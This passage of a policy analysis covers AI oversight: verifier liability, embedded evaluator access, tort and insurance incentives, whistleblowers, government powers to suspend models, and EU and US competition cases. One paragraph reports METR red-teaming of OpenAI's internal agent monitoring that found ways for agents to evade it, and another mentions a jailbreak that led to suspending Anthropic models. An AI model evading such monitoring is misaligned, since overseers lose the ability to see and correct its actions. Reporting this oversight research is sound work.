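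Victims of a catastrophe couldn't do much to keep verifiers honest either, because the U.S. House bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over such an event, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since nobody would put a small company at risk of a $100 billion lawsuit for a modest fee. But this protection leaves the loss of a license as almost the only penalty for careless work. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from pooled fees, as Anthropic suggested in its June framework, would reduce their temptation to be lenient without exposing them to ruinous lawsuits.

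### What voluntary access has achieved

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. The next month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

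With such access, two researchers, one of them from METR, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, as METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training runs when their work began, though it has since extended the monitoring. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI followed its published framework could easily have missed these gaps.

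But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, which gives the evaluator a reason to soften its criticism. A law could require companies to give the same depth of access.

Testers with more access to a model can be less independent. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes multiplying hours of outside testing by a score for access and a score for independence. In his illustrative scale, full access to a model's internal workings scores 1 and ordinary customer access scores 0.2. A thousand hours by a completely independent team with customer access would therefore count as 200, while a thousand hours by a half-independent team with full access would count as 500. The exact weights are arbitrary, but the proposal sensibly applies stricter controls to models with few counted hours. The developer would then bear the consequences of the regulator's ignorance and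 have a reason to let testers in.

The government could also do the testing itself. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to an Energy Department program before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Government testers don't need to please clients, but the work requires rare skills that labs pay very well for.

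### What follows a bad report

Even an honest report is of little use if the developer can ignore it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 14 days to tell its verifier how it will respond to a report, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate. The developer must also publish a redacted version of the report. But a developer that meets every deadline and fixes nothing doesn't seem to violate any of these duties. Bullock pointed out this gap in the June draft, and the July bill mostly leaves it open. Fathom also wants the government to be able to push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

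The standard is also weak, because a verifier would ask only whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $2 billion review would reduce that chance to 1%. If the model's benefits were worth $10 billion, it would pass without the review, because its expected harm is $5 billion. Yet the review would prevent $4 billion of expected harm for $2 billion. Under a better standard, the verifier would ask whether any further precaution is worth its cost.

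The bill's rulemaking powers could fix some of these problems. Within 180 days, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which developers must then follow. That would address a weakness in California's law, which xAI complies with, according to Bullock, by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms. A federal rule might also require each framework to commit the developer to fixing the problems its verifier finds, though a company could argue in court that such a rule goes beyond the statute.

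Much would depend on who served as Under Secretary. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote or a fixed term, and the bill provides no money for the work, as the Canary Institute points out in its critique. An administration that disliked the law could weaken it by withholding resources, without repealing it.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability has an advantage over inspection, because the government can make the developer pay for harm without knowing in advance which precautions work.

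Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a court would consider the $2 billion review part of reasonable care. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so under strict liability the review reduces its expected payments by 4% of its value (5% minus 1%), and the company does the review if it is worth more than $50 billion. Under negligence, the review removes the whole 5%, because a careful company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the threshold falls to $40 billion.

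Negligence therefore works better for companies that can't pay for a disaster, but it leaves the victims of a careful company without compensation. It also requires a court to decide what reasonable care was, and the developer has most of the evidence.

Anthropic could in principle pay for a $100 billion accident, though its value might collapse afterward. Proving what happened could be a bigger obstacle for victims. If they could show the model's role in only one case in ten, the review would save even a very rich company just $400 million under strict liability and $500 million under negligence, so the company would skip it under either rule. Incident reports and audits also help because victims can use them as evidence.

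A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. It encourages care only if those conditions are costly precautions, unlike the unenforceable safety plan in the Illinois bill that OpenAI at first supported. If certification is expensive, a safe harbor also favors large labs. Safe harbors can go out of date too, because a developer protected for running the standard tests of 2027 has little reason to run better ones in 2029. Legislators could instead treat compliance as evidence of care that victims may try to rebut.

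Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized the Illinois shield, suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could have become catastrophes. Suppose a disaster would cause $50 billion more harm than the developer could pay for, and one such disaster happens for every 1,000 minor accidents of the same kind. Adding $50 million to the damages in each minor case would make the developer pay that $50 billion in advance. But a court would have to estimate the ratio without ever having seen such a disaster.

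Insurance can turn a small chance of a huge loss into a bill that managers see every year, but it changes their behavior only if the policy is large. With $1 billion of cover, the review reduces the fair premium from $50 million to $10 million, and that $40 million saving is far less than the review costs. The cover would have to reach $50 billion for the saving to match the cost, and Anthropic has warned that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

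The American nuclear industry has a partial answer. Operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all operators must contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The law limits their liability beyond that, so the public bears the risk of a larger accident.

If five leading labs each pledged $10 billion, they could create a $50 billion pool, and each would have a financial reason to watch the others. But each would also pay only a fifth of the pooled cost of its own accident, so its contribution would have to rise with the risk it creates. A startup might be unable to afford the same pledge as OpenAI, so it could need a smaller one, in proportion to the danger its models pose.

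### Employees who report dangers

Employees often learn of a danger long before an auditor does. California's law protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they reasonably believe their company is endangering the public or breaking the law, according to ZwillGen. Companies must tell these staff their rights every year and send monthly updates on any investigation. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*.

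Legislators removed contractors from an earlier version of these protections, which could be a serious omission. In Anthropic's break-ins, for example, an outside company had configured the test environment, and its staff might have been the first to notice the mistake.

The June draft in Congress protected contractors, but only if they reported violations of federal law, according to DLA Piper. Bullock calls this a serious defect, since a lab could do something very dangerous that no law forbids. The July bill dropped the protections. Employees could still report confidentially to the government, but the bill wouldn't stop their employer from firing them.

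Whistleblower protection alone may not persuade lab employees to speak up, since they often own shares that would lose value. Under US securities law, whistleblowers can also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. At the same rate, California's maximum fine would yield a reward of at most $300,000, which may not tempt an engineer with several million dollars in stock. Larger fines would therefore make rewards more useful too.

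### Who can stop a model?

Fines and lawsuits come too late if a model is about to cause a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model, including its use inside the lab, if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk much as New York's law does.

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary finding | Lapses after 45 days at most |
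| Developer requests a hearing | Within 10 days of receiving the order |
| Secretary decides after the hearing | Within 30 days of the request |
| Secretary issues a final order on a written finding | Lapses after 90 days, renewable only on a new finding |
| Federal court reviews the order | Only after the final order, except for constitutional claims |

The Secretary must first give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. Anyone who disobeys an order risks a fine of $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. Without the prison term, a lab whose best model earns more than $10 million a day might keep selling it.

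Anthropic's draft bill would instead require a judge's approval before any halt. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance each day of causing $100 billion of harm, and a court takes ten days to decide. If the danger is real, waiting for the court would cost nearly $10 billion on average. If the alarm is false, a 45-day halt would cost the lab about $320 million, at the earlier rate of $50 million a week. On these numbers, halting immediately is better than waiting if at least about one alarm in 30 is real.

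This calculation assumes that officials act in good faith. A government could also use the power to punish a lab that criticized it or refused a contract. The lab's lost profit would be only part of the damage, because other labs would learn to keep quiet, and customers might move to companies with better political connections. Competitors would have a reason to bring officials alarming evidence about the lab. Anthropic's fear of this is plausible, since the June 2026 suspension came without due process, as Bullock points out.

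The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent such abuse by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreigners, might avoid the procedure. The June suspension used export-control law, and a similar one might be possible under the Act. Congress could close this gap by applying the same deadlines and hearings to any order that takes a frontier model off the market for security reasons.

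The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary control the review of the Secretary's own order for the first few weeks. The Secretary must show adequate evidence at the hearing, but can appoint the person who conducts it. Congress could instead let the order take effect at once and require a federal judge to review it within seven days. The government could act just as quickly, and a mistaken or vindictive halt would cost the lab about $50 million instead of $320 million. The judge might sometimes lift the halt on a dangerous model, so the government would need technical staff who could explain the danger within a week.

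## Competition law and safeguards against industry influence

Audits and fines can make a company test its models more carefully, but they don't reduce its market power or its influence over officials. Competition law deals with market power, and rules on lobbying, ethics and expertise deal with influence.

### How Europe picks its gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses need in order to reach customers. The Act lists the types of service it covers, such as search engines, app stores, operating systems and messaging. A service normally qualifies if it operates in at least three member countries and has more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, according to IT之家's *路透社：亚马逊 / 微软最赚钱的云业务在欧洲恐将列入“守门人”，面临最严监管*. Its owner must also have EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of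 at least €75 billion.

By April 2026 the EU had designated seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services under the DMA, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The seven are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, so the list includes all four platforms but no AI lab or chipmaker. Gatekeepers must let competitors' products work with theirs, let users take their data elsewhere and, in areas such as search ranking, stop favoring their own products. The DMA imposes obligations only on gatekeepers, so it can't protect a dominant firm by burdening startups with paperwork, as the GDPR may have.

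The Act's reach over AI assistants is uncertain. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that the Act covers a standalone AI product only if it fits one of the listed categories. One category is "virtual assistants", and Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* argues that the term could include ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI is probably large enough to be covered, since ChatGPT would pass the user threshold if one in 20 of its weekly users lived in the EU.

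The European Commission decided in its review of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) not to amend the law for AI, but it will consider whether to designate some AI assistants. Until it designates any, the DMA covers AI mainly where a gatekeeper builds it into a listed service, as Google does with Gemini on Android. The DMA restricts the platforms and, if anything, helps the AI labs.

Cloud computing is on the list, but Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services fall below the numerical thresholds. The Commission can still designate a service that is an important and entrenched gateway. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that both services meet this test, according to its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). It cited the cost of switching providers, and found that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when businesses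 choose a cloud provider. Amazon has about 30% of the European market and Microsoft 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

The final decision was still pending in early December. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reports that it will probably come within weeks and bring extra conditions. The companies would then have six months to comply. Amazon says the market is already competitive, and Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google's growing cloud business. Microsoft's complaint is reasonable, because a rule that covers the two largest providers but not Google, the third largest, would raise costs for Google's rivals.

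In its review, the Commission credits the DMA with a surge in the use of smaller browsers and with new services at more than 40 companies that use gatekeepers' data. The Commission had also fined Apple and Meta. But it was assessing its own work after only two years, and Google still has more than 90% of the EU search market, according to PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data*.

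### What the cases have changed

| Case | Incentive it targets | Change in conduct by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp (EU, Turkey) | Keeping rival assistants away from users | Meta replaced its ban with a fee before the EU ordered free access |
| Android and search data (EU) | Favoring Gemini and hoarding data | None due before January 2027 |
| Publishers' content (UK, EU) | Using other people's work without paying | Google lets publishers opt out |
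| Google search (US) | Paying for default placement and hoarding data | Limits on exclusive deals, but data sharing isn't ready |
| Partnerships with labs (US, UK) | Buying influence over a lab that is also a customer and rival | Little, and no deal blocked |
| Consumer risks from AI (US) | Leaving others to bear the harm | None visible |

Meta's WhatsApp policy is the clearest example of a platform using its control of distribution against AI rivals. On October 15, 2025, Meta barred general-purpose assistants from the software that connects businesses to WhatsApp, but gave those already on it, including ChatGPT and Copilot, three months to leave. Meta AI stayed on WhatsApp, and users in Turkey couldn't remove its icon, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*.

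The European Commission opened a case in December over Meta's ban on rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp. In March Meta let them back in for a fee, and in May it offered a free month, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission considered the fee as bad as the ban. On June 9 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and maintain it until the investigation ends, as it announced in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

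A company that disobeys such an order risks a fine of up to 10% of yearly turnover, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with $200 billion in turnover, the daily penalty could reach $27 million, compared with $1 million a day for most violations of the proposed FRONTIER Act. The order came nearly eight months after the ban, which is quick for an antitrust case but long enough for a small assistant to lose its users.

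Meta is appealing the EU order, complaining that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" will now use a paid product for free (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). OpenAI does benefit from the order, and it hardly needs a subsidy. Turkey's order looks better designed on this point, because it seems to allow a fee as long as the fee doesn't make the service unviable.

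The European Commission's measures will require Google to sell anonymized search data to competing search engines, including chatbots that search the web, from January 2027. The measures will also let Android users wake a competitor's assistant by voice and have it act inside other apps from July 2027 (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that the final decision puts five of the 12 features under a certification scheme that Google will run, which gives it back some control over its competitors.

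The publishers' case has produced the clearest change. Google's AI Overviews answer questions above the search results, partly from news articles that readers then don't need to open. On June 3, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI search features, to credit sources clearly and to report how users engage with the content. Google announced an opt-out the same day, with plans to offer it worldwide, according to Foo, in *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Googles AI search opt-out*. The CMA had proposed the requirement in January, and Google said in March that it was working on an opt-out, so the threat of an order may have been enough to prompt the change.

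However, an opt-out may not help publishers much. Suppose a newspaper gets 100 visits without AI summaries and 60 with them. If it opts out alone, Google can still write the summary from other newspapers, and its visits fall to 50. If all newspapers opt out, there is no summary and each gets 100. So no newspaper wants to opt out first, and an agreement to opt out together might break competition law.

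A right to payment would solve more of the problem, but the CMA plans to wait 12 months before deciding on fair terms (CMA, *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK*, 2026). The Commission is still investigating and has asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out. Five French publishers' groups added evidence in October (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026).

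In the US search case, the judge's final order of December 2025 requires Google to give competitors search data and ready-made results. The Justice Department had initially also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but it dropped that demand in March 2025, and Google later invested billions more in Anthropic. According to *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026), a technical committee told the judge in November 2026 that Google could share results with AI companies while blocking "grounding", which means basing a model's answers on retrieved pages. Grounding is much of the reason a chatbot would want the results, so blocking it would make the remedy less useful to OpenAI than to a small search engine.

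Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that nearly a year after the order, the data and results still weren't ready to share, and the judge was losing patience. Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned, and the government wants to end the advertising revenue sharing with Apple and others that the judge allowed (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026).

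Regulators have done least about the ties between platforms and labs. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had received shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and promises that the labs would spend much of the investment on their clouds. The staff warned that labs could find it hard to switch clouds and that investors could see sensitive information. The FTC brought no case, though Microsoft made a small concession during the study by giving up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board.

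The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published reports in 2023 and 2024 on foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. It found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large companies. It then examined five deals, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and blocked none. Several fell outside its merger powers, which generally apply only when the investor gains enough influence over the other company. Amazon's influence over Anthropic comes from their commercial contracts rather than voting rights, and merger law is poorly suited to influence of that kind.

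The FTC's 2026 inquiry instead concerns the risks that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers pose to consumers, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). The FTC was preparing to demand documents and testimony from organizations including METR, an independent evaluator. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports that an unnamed official stressed that the agency wasn't telling anyone to stop. Demands on METR could reveal a good deal, but they might also make labs more reluctant to give evaluators access.

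### When competition and safety conflict

More competition can make AI development more dangerous. A lab with close rivals may skip a worthwhile safety review because it would lose customers during the delay. A monopolist might do the review without being required to, because its customers have no alternative. Having more labs also raises the chance that at least one has a serious accident. If each lab has an independent 1% chance of one in a year, the combined chance is about 2% with two labs and nearly 10% with ten.

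Monopoly is also risky, because one flaw in a model that everybody uses could do damage everywhere at once, and regulators would depend on a single company for information. Rivals watch each other, even if their motives are mixed. For example, Amazon's researchers reportedly found the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Anthropic's best models. Requiring every lab to undergo a safety review would reduce the competitive pressure to skip one and still leave customers a choice.

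Most of the competition measures so far would probably do little to speed up the race, because they open up distribution and data without lowering the cost of training a leading model. They can still create security risks, since an assistant that books taxis and reads chats on someone's phone could do damage if its developer were careless. Certifying such assistants is sensible, but Google has an interest in being slow to certify Gemini's competitors. An independent certifier could check security without that conflict.

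Competition law can also make it harder for labs to cooperate on safety. Suppose five labs agree to delay their next models by three months for testing. The delay might prevent an accident, but it also relieves them of three months of competition, and a court can't easily tell which was their aim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its defense that price competition leads to unsafe structures. Companies have also colluded to hold back improvements, as when BMW, Volkswagen and Daimler agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The EU fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for this in 2021.

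AI labs take much less legal risk by sharing test methods or warnings about attacks than by agreeing on when to train or release models. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that exchanging information on cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and the leading labs already share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. No regulator is known to have sued AI labs over joint safety work. Competition law probably deters mainly agreements on timing, though a lab that doesn't want to slow down could also use the law as an excuse.

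Such agreements also require labs to know what their competitors are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can stop racing if each quickly sees that the other has stopped. But a cartel would also exchange launch plans. An agency or independent evaluator could instead confirm that each lab had kept its promise without passing the details to its competitors.

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. It has no real enforcement. The president's approval may not protect the companies from antitrust liability if they coordinate releases. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had encouraged it. Congress could exempt agreements that a public agency has approved and supervises. It could also require release delays by law, which would bind companies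 that refused to sign.

### Safeguards against influence

Wei and colleagues recommend technical experts in government and civil society, independent research funding, stricter transparency and ethics rules, better access for civil society and other procedural safeguards. Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies and call for binding rules on how officials deal with industry. Neither study tested whether these measures work on AI companies. The evidence comes from other fields, and most of it documents the problem of industry influence rather than the effectiveness of safeguards against it.

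Governments have made more progress on hiring technical staff than on other safeguards. The United States has CAISI, Britain has its AI Security Institute and the EU has its AI Office. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that US state legislatures with fewer resources were more likely to copy bills from a business-backed group. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view that officials rely on industry for work they can't do themselves. Hiring experts is also fairly cheap. Two hundred engineers at $500,000 a year would cost $100 million annually, much less than the $180 million that AI companies and their backers put into political groups before the midterms. Keeping those engineers would be harder, since the labs can offer them shares.

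The best evidence on how funding affects research comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review of earlier comparisons found that studies funded by drug and device makers reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Independent funding for AI research is small compared with the labs' budgets, and some of it comes with industry support. For example, a US pilot program that gives academics computing power has relied partly on donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Birhane and colleagues point out that technology companies also sponsor the main conferences on harm from algorithms. One of these conferences published their paper, so sponsorship doesn't always lead to research that favors the sponsors.

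US law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House can grant waivers. David Sacks received them, which let him advise on AI policy while keeping some of his investments. Many governments also make former officials wait before they lobby. Economists have good evidence that connections are worth money, because they found that when a US senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost about 24% of their revenue. A waiting period makes such connections less valuable, but a long one could deter the engineers that governments need to hire.

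Lobbying disclosure is widespread and can be useful despite gaps, such as the phone calls that American reports usually leave out. Before the AI Act was final, the public learned what OpenAI had told EU officials about GPT-3 because *Time* magazine requested the documents. Nobody has shown that the disclosure changed the Act. Requiring officials to log every contact about a pending measure within a few days would at least let opponents reply in time.

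Limits on industry's role in writing standards are the weakest of these safeguards. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company complies if it follows the official European standards, so whoever writes the standards largely decides what the law requires. Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found outsized industry influence over these standards. They also cite a report that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice weakened its human-rights protections until they were optional. The EU helps pay for consumer groups and unions to take part in standard-setting, but it does not cap companies' seats.

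A strict cap on industry participation in setting standards could backfire, because the labs know things about their models that nobody else does. Companies could instead give evidence and answer questions, while only others vote. The AI Act also allows the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards are inadequate, but it would need engineers who can judge whether they are.
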